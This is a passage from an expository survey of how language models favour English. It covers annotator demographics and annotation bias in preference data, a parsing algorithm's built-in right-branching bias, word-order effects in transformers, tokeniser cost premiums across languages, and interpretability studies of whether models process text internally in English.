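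*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages in 35 languages for the OpenAssistant project. English and Spanish dominated the data. The project had grown out of an English-speaking community of open-source developers, and well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised it, so a language's share of the data depended partly on who had heard about the project. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The survey went out on the project's chat server, so it probably over-represents the keenest members. These members also matter most, because a small number of people contributed a large share of the data.

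LMArena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, covers 96 languages, but the vast majority of its data is also in English, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 paid annotators in 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues hired Scale AI for the English parts and Translated, a translation company, for the multilingual part. In the general English part, 57% of annotators were in the United States and 17% in the United Kingdom. The multilingual annotators were more spread out, with 13% in China, 7% in South Korea, 6% in Taiwan and 6% in the United States.

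Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual comparisons, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10% each. These shares follow the languages in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by April 2023. Early users of an American chatbot therefore strongly influenced which languages got preference data. Aya, another well-known open multilingual collection, would not supply the missing data for reward models, because it consists of example answers for instruction tuning.

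The multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language but did not have to live where it is spoken. Russian makes up 6% of the comparisons, yet the published list of annotator locations does not include Russia. This makes no difference for many questions, but a fluent speaker who lives abroad may miss a mistake in an answer about local prices or schools. Local annotators would not have helped the tenant in Izmir, because the instructions told annotators to skip requests for legal advice.

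### Errors that annotators share

Bad screening mostly adds noise, which lowers agreement, so a careful developer can detect it. Annotation bias is harder to detect because it pushes many labels in the same direction. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025) divides this bias into three kinds by source.

Instruction bias comes from how the task is designed. In a common task, annotators mark a text as positive, negative or neutral, which leaves no good option for irony or mixed feelings. Every annotator may understand an ironic review and still have to give it a misleading label.

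Annotator bias comes from annotators' backgrounds. For instance, people unfamiliar with African-American English have labelled friendly phrases in it as hateful. Systems trained on those labels then flag Black speakers' harmless messages more often than other people's. A majority vote won't correct this if most of the annotators are unfamiliar with the dialect.

A task has contextual and cultural bias when it assumes one society's norms. Cui and colleagues cite an experiment in which hate speech detectors trained on American data were tested on text translated from languages such as Korean and Arabic. Accuracy, measured by a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell by up to 42%, and the detectors missed four times as many hateful texts. Cui and colleagues blame the American labels, since societies differ in which groups are targets of hatred and what counts as offensive. That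 is plausible, but translation can also soften or remove an insult, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

The three kinds often occur together. Annotators are more likely to misjudge African-American English, for example, if the instructions never mention dialects.

High agreement between annotators can't rule out any of them. Klie and colleagues distinguish reliability, whether repeating the work gives the same labels, from validity, whether the labels capture what they are meant to. Agreement measures only reliability, which is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

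The HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines told annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language, but also to consider it reasonable to assume that the user was fluent in English. An English answer to a Chinese question would lose two points for clarity on a five-point scale, while a Japanese answer would lose four. Both answers are equally useless to a Chinese user who reads neither English nor Japanese. A reward model trained on the resulting preferences could learn that answering in English is only a moderate fault. Careful annotators in Beijing could all apply the rule and agree perfectly, so agreement statistics would not reveal the problem.

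MENLO raises a similar concern, although its annotators were native speakers. Its prompts began as English templates, which native speakers translated and adapted. Whitehouse and colleagues accept that prompts written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers talk. The rubric's criteria for a good tone include asking tailored follow-up questions and showing curiosity about the user. One criterion rewards using Meta's own Reels feature where relevant. Speakers of some languages may find a chatbot's personal questions intrusive, but an annotator who follows the rubric has to reward them. High agreement across 47 language varieties shows that annotators can apply this standard consistently, but not that they would have chosen it.

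Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Cui and colleagues point out that disagreement between cultures may reflect real differences, yet developers often treat it as error and remove it. HelpSteer3-Preference collected three to five ratings for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most closely. Its Chinese questions use both the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and its annotators came from all three places. Suppose three annotators from the mainland and two from Taiwan rate answers to a question on which the two societies differ. If the annotators within each group agree, the procedure discards both Taiwanese ratings, and the dataset records a unanimous Chinese preference.

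## Formal analysis: a parsing algorithm that suited English

A system's design can favour English, as can poor recruitment and badly written guidelines. The effect of design is harder to test because two languages never differ in just one way. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, found a case that anyone can check by hand. Several research groups had been using the same parsing algorithm to measure how much grammar language models learn from plain text. Even with random input, the algorithm was more likely to produce sentence structures typical of English than those typical of Japanese.

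### Right-branching and left-branching sentences

A parse tree shows how the words in a sentence group into phrases, and how those phrases group into larger ones. Brackets can show the same thing on one line. In "I think that the cat eats", the part after "I" has this structure:

think (that (the cat eats))

The Japanese equivalent is *neko ga taberu to omou*, where *ga* marks the subject. Word for word it is "cat eats that think", and the brackets pile up at the other end:

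((neko ga taberu) to) omou

The English phrase is right-branching, because its smaller phrases nest towards the right, while the Japanese one is left-branching. English trees tend to branch right, and Japanese and Korean trees tend to branch left, as Tseng, Lai and Lee (2023) note in *Cascading and Direct Approaches to Unsupervised Constituency Parsing on Spoken Sentences*. Each language has exceptions, such as the English phrase "very old cats", which branches left: ((very old) cats).

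These tendencies are strong enough for a program to score well without learning anything. Researchers grade a parser, a program that produces parse trees, by comparing its trees with ones that linguists have drawn. The usual score, F1, combines the share of the program's phrases that the linguists also marked with the share of the linguists' phrases that the program found. A perfect match scores 100. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (Maveli and Cohen, 2021) lists scores for sentences of up to ten words. A program that always branches right gets 58.5 in English and 22.9 in Japanese, while one that always branches left gets 17.4 in English and 51.6 in Japanese.

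### The splitting rule

The algorithm comes from Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*. Their language model gives each word a score, and a high score suggests that a large new phrase starts at that word. The algorithm then turns the scores into a tree:

1. Find the word with the highest score and split the sentence just before it.
2. If that word comes first, split just after it instead.
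3. Do the same within each part until every word stands alone.

A three-word sentence has two possible trees, and its three scores can come in six orders. If the scores are random, all six orders are equally likely.

| Word with the highest score | Number of orders | Resulting tree |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Right-branching: (1 (2 3)) |
| Second | 2 | Right-branching: (1 (2 3)) |
| Third | 2 | Left-branching: ((1 2) 3) |

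Four of the six orders give the right-branching tree and two give the left-branching one, whereas a fair method would give three each. With random scores, the algorithm would correctly parse "cats eat mice" as (cats (eat mice)) two-thirds of the time, but would correctly parse "very old cats" as ((very old) cats) only one-third of the time.

The imbalance comes from the second row, where the middle word has the highest score. The split could go on either side of that word, but the rule always puts the split before it. Dyer and colleagues found that the same ratio holds in longer sentences, where random scores are twice as likely to group the last few words as the first few. They also described a mirror-image version of the algorithm, which splits after the highest-scoring word and leans left by the same amount.

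Some trees are impossible under this rule. One of them is the correct tree for "Some trees grow branches leftwards":

((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

To separate "some trees" from the rest, "grow" must have the highest score. But "grow" is then the first word of the remaining part and still has the highest score, so the next split separates it from "branches leftwards". No set of scores can split off "some trees" and then group "grow branches" before adding "leftwards".

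The algorithm can reach every tree for three or four words, and 13 of the 14 trees for five words. The share keeps falling as sentences get longer, to 2,327 of 4,862 trees for ten words.

### How much the bias mattered

Dyer and colleagues estimated the effect on WSJ10, a set of 7,422 sentences of up to ten words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Random trees from the right-leaning algorithm had an average F1 of 37.5, compared with 31.6 for the left-leaning version and 33.7 for trees drawn with equal probability from all the possible ones. The lean to the right therefore raised the English score by 3.8 points over equal-probability sampling, without any knowledge of grammar.

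They also tested a trained model. *Ordered Neurons* (2018) had used the algorithm to report state-of-the-art results with a modified LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The modification was meant to mimic the way phrases nest. Dyer and colleagues instead trained an ordinary LSTM and scored each word by how much memory the model erased there. This model scored 60.1 on WSJ10 with the right-leaning algorithm and 46.3 with the left-leaning one. The modified LSTM had scored 65.1, so the modification had added fairly little.

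The drop from 60.1 to 46.3 probably overstates the bias. An LSTM might be expected to erase the most memory when a new phrase begins, which is a good reason to split before the word. The left-leaning version would then put many boundaries in the wrong place. But even in English, 60.1 is lower than the 61.7 that a program that always branched right scored in Shen and colleagues' tests on WSJ10. The F1 score alone can't show whether the LSTM had learned English grammar or was just producing many right-branching trees.

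One way to remove the bias is to score the gaps between words instead of the words. Three words have two gaps, and with random scores each gap is equally likely to score higher, so the two trees are equally likely. Once the algorithm has split at a gap, that gap lies outside both parts and can't affect later splits, which makes every tree reachable. The other way is to score every possible phrase. Parsers that learn from linguists' trees already used both methods. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to find something inside an ordinary language model that could serve as the score for a gap or a phrase.

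They did not object to building a parser for one language, provided that researchers say so and don't compare it with systems meant for any language. Maveli and Cohen openly told their parser which way each language branches, and treated this as a form of supervision. When they gave the English parser the left-branching setting they had used for Japanese, its first stage had an F1 of 11.2, compared with 55.9 under the usual setting.

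Maveli and Cohen also report that Shen and colleagues' model scored 58.4 on short English sentences, almost the same as a baseline that always branches right. On short Japanese sentences it scored 30.1, far below the 51.6 for always branching left. The splitting rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it made a difference of only a few points when the scores were random. Other parts of the model may also have suited English, or the Japanese data may have been harder to learn from.

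### Separating the measuring tool from the model

*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares English with reversed English to avoid comparing two different languages. Reversing "think that the cat eats" gives "eats cat the that think", which has the same words and phrases but branches left. An unbiased method should score about the same on both.

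When parsing algorithms were given random scores, Shen and colleagues' algorithm did 3.22 points better on real English than on reversed English, and another algorithm, MART, did 10.70 points better. In German, where the test sentences tended to branch left, MART did 8.12 points worse on the real language than on its reverse. Two other algorithms had gaps of less than 0.1 points in English. One was inspired by Shen and colleagues' work, so the bias was avoidable.

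The choice of what to extract from the model also affected the results. Some methods build trees from attention, the weights a model gives to other words as it processes each one. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a word can attend only to itself and earlier words. This restriction gave real English a 7.27-point advantage over reversed English, even though the weights were random.

Finally, Li and colleagues trained models on real and reversed English and extracted the trees using only unbiased methods. The gap between real and reversed English was −0.30 for BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, −2.24 for GPT-2, and +2.50 for an LSTM. Separate training runs of GPT-2 could differ by about 1.5 points, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. The largest biases came from the parsing tools. For example, MART with BERT scored 35.82 on real English and 19.52 on reversed English.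 A program that used no model and always branched right also scored 35.82 on real English.

This evidence concerns methods for measuring what models know about grammar. Reward models don't use the splitting algorithm to score answers, and chatbots don't use it to write replies. Wu and colleagues later cited Dyer and colleagues when they suggested that modelling assumptions might favour English reward models. The proof shows that a design choice can favour English, but it doesn't show that this one affects reward models. It applies more directly to testing. A developer who used the algorithm to compare a model's grammar in English and Turkish, which also puts its verbs last, could conclude that the model had learned Turkish grammar badly when the test was partly at fault.

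### Whether transformers favour English word order

Language models could still have their own bias. Nearly all of today's chatbots use the transformer, a design that relies on attention. If English word order were easier for transformers to learn, English would have an advantage that more Turkish data might not remove.

White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, tested this with 64 invented languages. They wrote a small grammar with six switches, each of which reversed the order of one kind of phrase. For example, one switch put the object before or after the verb, and another put the adjective before or after the noun. They then generated the same sentences from made-up words under every combination of switches, so the languages differed only in word order. One combination roughly matched English, and another matched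 Japanese.

The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. LSTMs did about equally well on all 64 languages. Transformers varied much more, and tended to do better with Japanese-like, left-branching word orders than with English-like ones. Transformers did about as well with object-verb-subject order, which is very rare among real languages, as with subject-object-verb order, the most common.

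Later work has complicated this picture. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, trained models on sentences of three to eight words in 96 invented languages and tested them on sentences of up to 20 words. Models generally performed better on the longer sentences when the word order was common among the world's languages. The pattern was clearest for simple recurrent networks, which have the most limited memory, and weakest for transformers.

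An advantage for common word orders would favor the order of Japanese and Turkish over that of English. In El-Naggar and colleagues' figures, 54% of languages put the subject first and the verb last, as those two do, while 23% use the English order of subject, verb and object. On the longest sentences, the LSTMs predicted the Japanese-like order better, with an average perplexity of 131.9, compared with 160.7 for the English-like order.

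Invented languages have no meaning, so a model can't use the fact that cats are more likely to eat mice than the reverse. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, kept the meaning by altering real text. They took 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia and reversed one kind of phrase at a time, so that "in the house" became "the house in". Each altered language branched one way in most kinds of phrase and the other way in one kind, a mix found in few real languages.

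By the end of training, two kinds of transformer predicted most of the altered languages about as well as the real ones. Only one of the ten altered versions, English with its verbs and objects swapped, had significantly worse perplexity. But when the models had to choose between the correct and incorrect order of a phrase, those trained on the real languages did better over the course of training in all ten comparisons. This suggests that transformers learn consistent branching more easily in both English and Japanese. The evidence is tentative because the software that reversed the phrases made mistakes. Only about 74% of its English verb-object swaps were correct, and Xu and colleagues accept that such errors could explain some or all of the difference.

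Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026) make the most direct comparison of invented and real languages, in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*. They trained small transformers on 192 invented languages and again found an advantage for left-branching orders. They then examined existing models of the same basic design, each trained on one of 68 real languages. Each language had four models, trained on different amounts of text from 5 MB to 1 GB. The amounts were adjusted so that every language had roughly the same content, because some scripts take more storage than others.

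The researchers compared languages by counting the bits each model needed to encode the same set of translated sentences, then dividing by the number of characters in the English version. Fewer bits mean better predictions. With 5 MB of training text, the median was 2.13 bits both for languages with the English order and for languages with the Japanese order. With 1 GB, it was 1.32 for the English order and 1.45 for the Japanese order, about 10% more.

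A built-in preference for English word order should persist when the words are invented, so Arzt and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data. The amount of text was matched, so they suspect its quality, because web text in languages with fewer resources tends to contain more errors and junk. Results from multilingual models gave some support to the idea that resources matter more than word order. Two model families did better on languages with the English order. A third, BLOOM, did not, and most of its languages with that order were African languages with very little training text.

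The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Arzt and colleagues had no direct measure of text quality. When they allowed for each language's resources, the complexity of its word forms and how much of its text came from web crawls, the growth in the gap shrank by only about a fifth. Transformers may also handle word order differently when sentences have meaning, and experiments with invented languages can't test this. The test sentences were translations, so translationese may have made some languages look easier than others.

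## Inspection of trained models: how text is split and whether English is used internally

Experiments with invented languages show what a model's design might favour. To learn what happens in the models people use, researchers have inspected trained models. They have counted how many tokens each language needs and decoded internal calculations to see whether a model uses English as an intermediate step when answering a question in French or Chinese.

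### How a tokeniser learns its vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and a byte has 256 possible values, so the tokeniser starts with 256 tokens that can represent any text. It then finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and adds that pair to its vocabulary as a new token. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early, followed by "th" and "e". The tokeniser repeats this process until its vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose, typically between 32,000 and 262,000 tokens.

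If the sample is mostly English, most merges build English tokens. Common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages stay split into several. Other scripts also need more merges because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. The first merges for a language like Bulgarian only join the bytes of single letters.

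"Have a great day!" has 17 characters and takes up 17 bytes. The tokeniser for the original ChatGPT and GPT-4 splits it into five tokens, one for each word and one for the exclamation mark. The Bulgarian equivalent, *Приятен ден!*, has only 12 characters but takes up 22 bytes. A tokeniser with both Bulgarian words in its vocabulary would need three tokens. One with only the individual letters would need 12, and one with no Cyrillic would need 22.

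Real tokenisers fall between these extremes. GPT-2's tokeniser split the four-letter Bulgarian word *защо* ("why") into six tokens, because it had learned *а* and *о* but not *з* or *щ*. This example comes from *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023), the study that made the problem widely known. A tokeniser learns whatever is frequent in its sample, which may not be what people write most. For example, the same study found that GPT-2 had a single token for the Japanese name of the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins but needed three for the common character meaning "to say".

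Petrov and colleagues compared 17 tokenisers on 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each translation by the number in English and called the result the premium. For the ChatGPT and GPT-4 tokeniser, the premium was 1.48 for Portuguese, 2.64 for Bulgarian, 3.04 for Arabic and 15.05 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

These premiums depend heavily on which languages the developers designed the tokeniser for. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, had a premium of 12.48 with the GPT-4 tokeniser, but only 1.21 with the tokeniser of MuRIL, a model built for 16 Indian languages and English. Petrov and colleagues also found that English needed 1.83 times as many tokens as Arabic with a tokeniser designed for Arabic.

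### Premiums in current tokenisers

Newer tokenisers treat many languages better. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured those of seven widely used model families on 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. These are some of the premiums:

| Tokeniser | French | Chinese (simplified) | Arabic | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
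| Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.73 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 1.66 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

Most of these tokenisers now use about as many tokens for Arabic as for French. Hindi needs a third more tokens than English with Google's Gemma 3 but four and a half times as many with Alibaba's Qwen3, so a Hindi speaker's bill depends a lot on the choice of model. The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports a similar median of 1.88 for African languages with OpenAI's current tokeniser. The ratios ranged from 1.35 for Hausa, which was in Latin script, to 8.92 for N'Ko, which has its own script.

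Part of the premium comes from the length of the French text rather than from how the tokeniser splits words. The French translations had 18% more characters than the English, and OpenAI's tokeniser used 15% more tokens per character, which multiply to give the premium of 1.36. Translations often run longer than their originals, so text first written in French might have a slightly lower premium.

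A low premium can also mislead. The tokeniser for Anthropic's recent Claude models has a French premium of 1.45, lower than Llama 3's, but it splits all text into smaller pieces. It used 84,000 tokens for the English news sentences, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) measured text first written in each of the European Union's 24 official languages. On average, the newer Claude tokeniser used 50% more tokens than the median model, ranging from 11% more for Bulgarian to 92% more for German. Some older-style tokenisers produce misleadingly low token counts. *Inherited Weights* (2026) warns that a tokeniser that doesn't cover a script may replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the count but leaves the model unable to read the text.

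### Price, speed and context

Companies usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, a request that costs $1.00 in English costs $1.31 to $1.58 in French on these tokenisers. Models also write one token at a time, so an answer that needs twice as many tokens takes roughly twice as long to generate.

The premium also reduces how much text a model can read at once. The French text that fits in a 128,000-token context window would take 81,000 to 98,000 tokens in English. For Hindi on Qwen3, the figure is about 28,000. A long rental contract might fit in English, while its Hindi version would have to be cut short.

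Long conversations can widen the price gap between languages. In September 2026, Google charged $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 on longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation in which each turn added the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens and the software resent the whole history each time. Because the French text used 1.41 times as many tokens, the French conversation reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 to turn 40, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as its English equivalent. By turn 40, the French user would have paid about $17.40 and the English user $8.20. Many providers offer discounts on repeated text, which would lower both bills.

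It is less clear whether extra tokens make the answers worse. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's models in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more for poorer results. But languages that need more tokens also tend to have less training data, which could explain the poor results by itself. Comparing tokenisers within one language only partly avoids this problem. *LAMB* (2026) compared 12 tokenisers on Latin and found that models that used more tokens per word scored worse at identifying parts of speech (a correlation of −0.94). However, the tokenisers that split Latin least had probably seen the most Latin, and so had their models. The paper's new Latin model split words more finely than any other Latin-specific model, yet had the best scores. Premiums are therefore good evidence of unequal costs, but *TokEval* rightly cautions that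 they don't directly measure differences in ability.

### Why equal data does not give equal premiums

Adding text in a language reduces its premium but does not remove it, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the only cause. Serval trained tokenisers on different mixtures of French and English from the European Parliament's proceedings, with the total amount of text and the vocabulary size fixed. Raising the French share from 0% to 25% cut the French premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it further helped French little and increased the number of tokens needed for English.

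In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers covering 97 languages, each on a single language so that no languages had to share a vocabulary. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed far more tokens than others for the same content. The researchers then retrained tokenisers for seven of the worst-affected languages on translated text, which matched the test material more closely, but this made little difference.

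Vocabulary size and the practice of splitting text at spaces mattered more. Most tokenisers split at spaces before merging, so no token can cover more than one word. This affects languages differently because some use more spaces than others to say the same thing. Arnett and colleagues reduced the differences between languages by allowing merges across spaces, and by choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language. The usual settings, one vocabulary size and a split at every space, are modelling assumptions that suit some languages better than others. They affect the models people use every day, unlike the parsing algorithm that favoured right-branching trees.

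### Word structure or amount of data

Turkish may have a further disadvantage. It is agglutinative, meaning it builds long words, such as *artırabilir*, from suffixes that mostly carry one piece of meaning each. English is fusional, so one ending can carry several pieces of meaning, as when the "-s" in "eats" marks person, number and tense. Language models tend to predict fusional languages better, but researchers disagree about whether word structure (morphology) is the cause.

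In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) first confirmed this performance gap. One of their tests used 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages with matched numbers of tokens. Models trained on agglutinative languages had higher perplexity, meaning they made worse predictions, even after accounting for model size and the amount of data. Arnett and Bergen then tested three explanations.

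The first explanation was that tokenisers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. The researchers checked how often a tokeniser cut words at the boundary between stem and ending in 22 languages. It did so more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), the opposite of what this explanation predicts. They then looked at how efficiently tokenisers used their vocabularies. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens had no detectable relationship with perplexity. A measure of how evenly the tokeniser used its vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.

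The last explanation was the amount of data. Another set of models, called Goldfish, were trained on proportionally more text for languages that need more bytes for the same content. Among these models, average perplexity was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that morphology doesn't make a language harder to model, and that the gap comes from differences in the amount of training data.

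In *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025) objected to all three tests. The check on word boundaries covered only one boundary per word. The Turkish *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) consists of *araba*, *lar* and *ı*. A tokeniser that produces *araba* and *ları* gets full marks despite missing the second boundary. A tokeniser that cuts "gathered" into eight single letters also gets full marks. Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in 13 languages and found that, in almost every language, tokenisers missed the boundaries between suffixes more often than those after the stem. Neither type of language had consistently better scores overall.

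They also argue that perplexities from different tokenisers aren't comparable. Perplexity is averaged per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 100. If the tokeniser splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, although the model was no better at predicting the word. This objection weakens the evidence for the original gap as much as the evidence that it disappeared.

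The result for data is suggestive at best. The 8% difference narrowly misses statistical significance but may still be real. The Goldfish models also had larger vocabularies than the earlier models and covered a different set of languages, so something other than the correction for bytes may have narrowed the gap.

In their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Shani, Reif and colleagues argue that rich morphology harms performance under some tokenisers and data budgets but largely stops doing so under others. This fits most of the evidence, though the survey relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's disputed results. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) also supports the data explanation, but it covers only four languages and uses the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount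 of training text. Nobody has shown that Turkish is inherently hard for a language model. A developer would do well to collect more Turkish text and improve the tokeniser, since a shortage of text or a poor tokeniser could be holding the model back.

### Decoding the middle layers

After the tokeniser has done its work, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector *h* by a large table *U* to get a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities:

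z = U h,  P(token t) = e^(z_t) ÷ (sum of e^z over all tokens)

The vector has the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step to the vector from any earlier layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. Each prompt had to have one obvious answer that clearly belonged to one language. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur*, and the model had to supply the Chinese translation, 花 ("flower"). In others, it had to repeat a word or fill in a gap in a sentence. The researchers used 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English translations,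 and ran similar tests in German, French and Russian.

In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the logit lens gave nothing recognisable for the first 40. From about layer 41, it gave the right word in English, "flower". The Chinese word overtook the English one only in about the last ten layers. The smaller models showed a similar pattern. The task did not involve English, so these results are consistent with Llama 2 working in English and translating at the end.

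Wendler and colleagues more cautiously suggest that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words because the training data contained so much English. The logit lens shows only the part of a vector that affects the choice of the next word. They found that this part stayed small through the middle layers, at around 20% of the level for an actual word, so most of the vector held other information, such as the context and the language of the answer.

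The researchers also found a possible link between tokenisation and the model's internal use of English. When the model had to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese appeared as early as English, whereas English came first in the other languages. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Giving a language more whole-word tokens might therefore make the model rely less on English internally, though the researchers didn't test this directly.

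### An English-like internal language or shared concepts

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write whole sentences instead of single words, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in the earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a calm lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but grammatical words such as *le* and *du* did not.

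The Mandarin results are the easiest to interpret. Dutch and French share some spellings with English, so a decoded word like "fruit" may not be English. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23. Aya 23's training covered 23 languages, the most of the four, while Schut and colleagues list Gemma 2 as trained only on English. More multilingual training may weaken the role of English, but this comparison can't establish that because it covers only four models, which also differ in size and design.

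Schut and colleagues then tested whether they could make the models produce a chosen word by changing their internal vectors. To make a model write about love, for example, researchers can subtract its vector for "hate" from its vector for "love" and add the difference, called a steering vector, while it writes. Schut and colleagues made steering vectors from sentences in each language. Those made from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers argue that if concepts were fully shared, every language should have worked equally well.

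The steering results show that English has an advantage inside these models, but they don't establish that the models use English internally. The models are best at English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all their languages share.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a different method to study a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they broke down its activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Some represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite, while separate features represented the language of the answer.

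The researchers tested this account by replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they instead replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Swapping the language features made it give the same answer in a different language. These experiments are stronger evidence for shared concepts than decoded words are, because they changed the model's output. However, the synonym swap required unnaturally strong activation, about four to six times the normal level.

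The shared features for "large" were still often connected more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as multilingual, with English as its default output.

Anthropic researchers also compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in French and Chinese translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Claude had written the translations, which may have kept them unusually close to the originals. In a brief follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that the overlap between English and French was greater for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. The reverse was true for unrelated sentences, so the model was probably building up a representation of the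 meaning shared by both languages as it read. A one-line question may give it less chance to do so than a long document.

Later work suggests that shared concepts don't depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated or when English was absent. Schut and colleagues cite related work in which two models trained heavily on Japanese leaned towards Japanese internally. The language a model leans towards therefore seems to depend on its training mix, and most models lean towards English because developers train them on so much English text.

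*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) challenges the view that models work internally in English. In every language tested, GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation. Llama and Mistral models usually did too, with Arabic as an exception. If the models worked in English, translating the questions first should have made the task easier. But translation can lose details that matter to the answer, so these results are better evidence about whether translating questions is useful in practice than about what happens inside the model.

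The combined evidence best supports the view that models trained mostly on English use concepts that are shared across languages but lie closer to English. This would help explain cross-lingual transfer. If an English and a Turkish question about rent activate many of the same features, training on the English one should also change the answer to the Turkish one. This shared structure may also be relevant to a finding that training reward models on English preferences disturbs their internal representations least.

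### Whether the leaning harms users

None of these studies shows that an internal leaning towards English makes answers worse for people who speak other languages. Wendler and colleagues leave the question to future research. Schut and colleagues think the leaning probably contributes to Western bias, but the studies they cite for this examined models' answers and didn't trace the bias to the internal leaning.

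A model that passes through the English word "flower" on the way to 花 does no harm to a Chinese user. Passing through English could even help. The Turkish *ev sahibi* can mean a landlord, a homeowner or the host of a party, and a representation close to the English "landlord" would be the right one for the tenant in Izmir. But it would do harm if it also brought in American assumptions about leases. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with the logit lens, because it shows which word a vector is close to, not which facts the model goes on to use.

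The methods also miss a lot. The logit lens works best on single words with obvious translations, which are the least likely to differ in meaning between cultures. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes.

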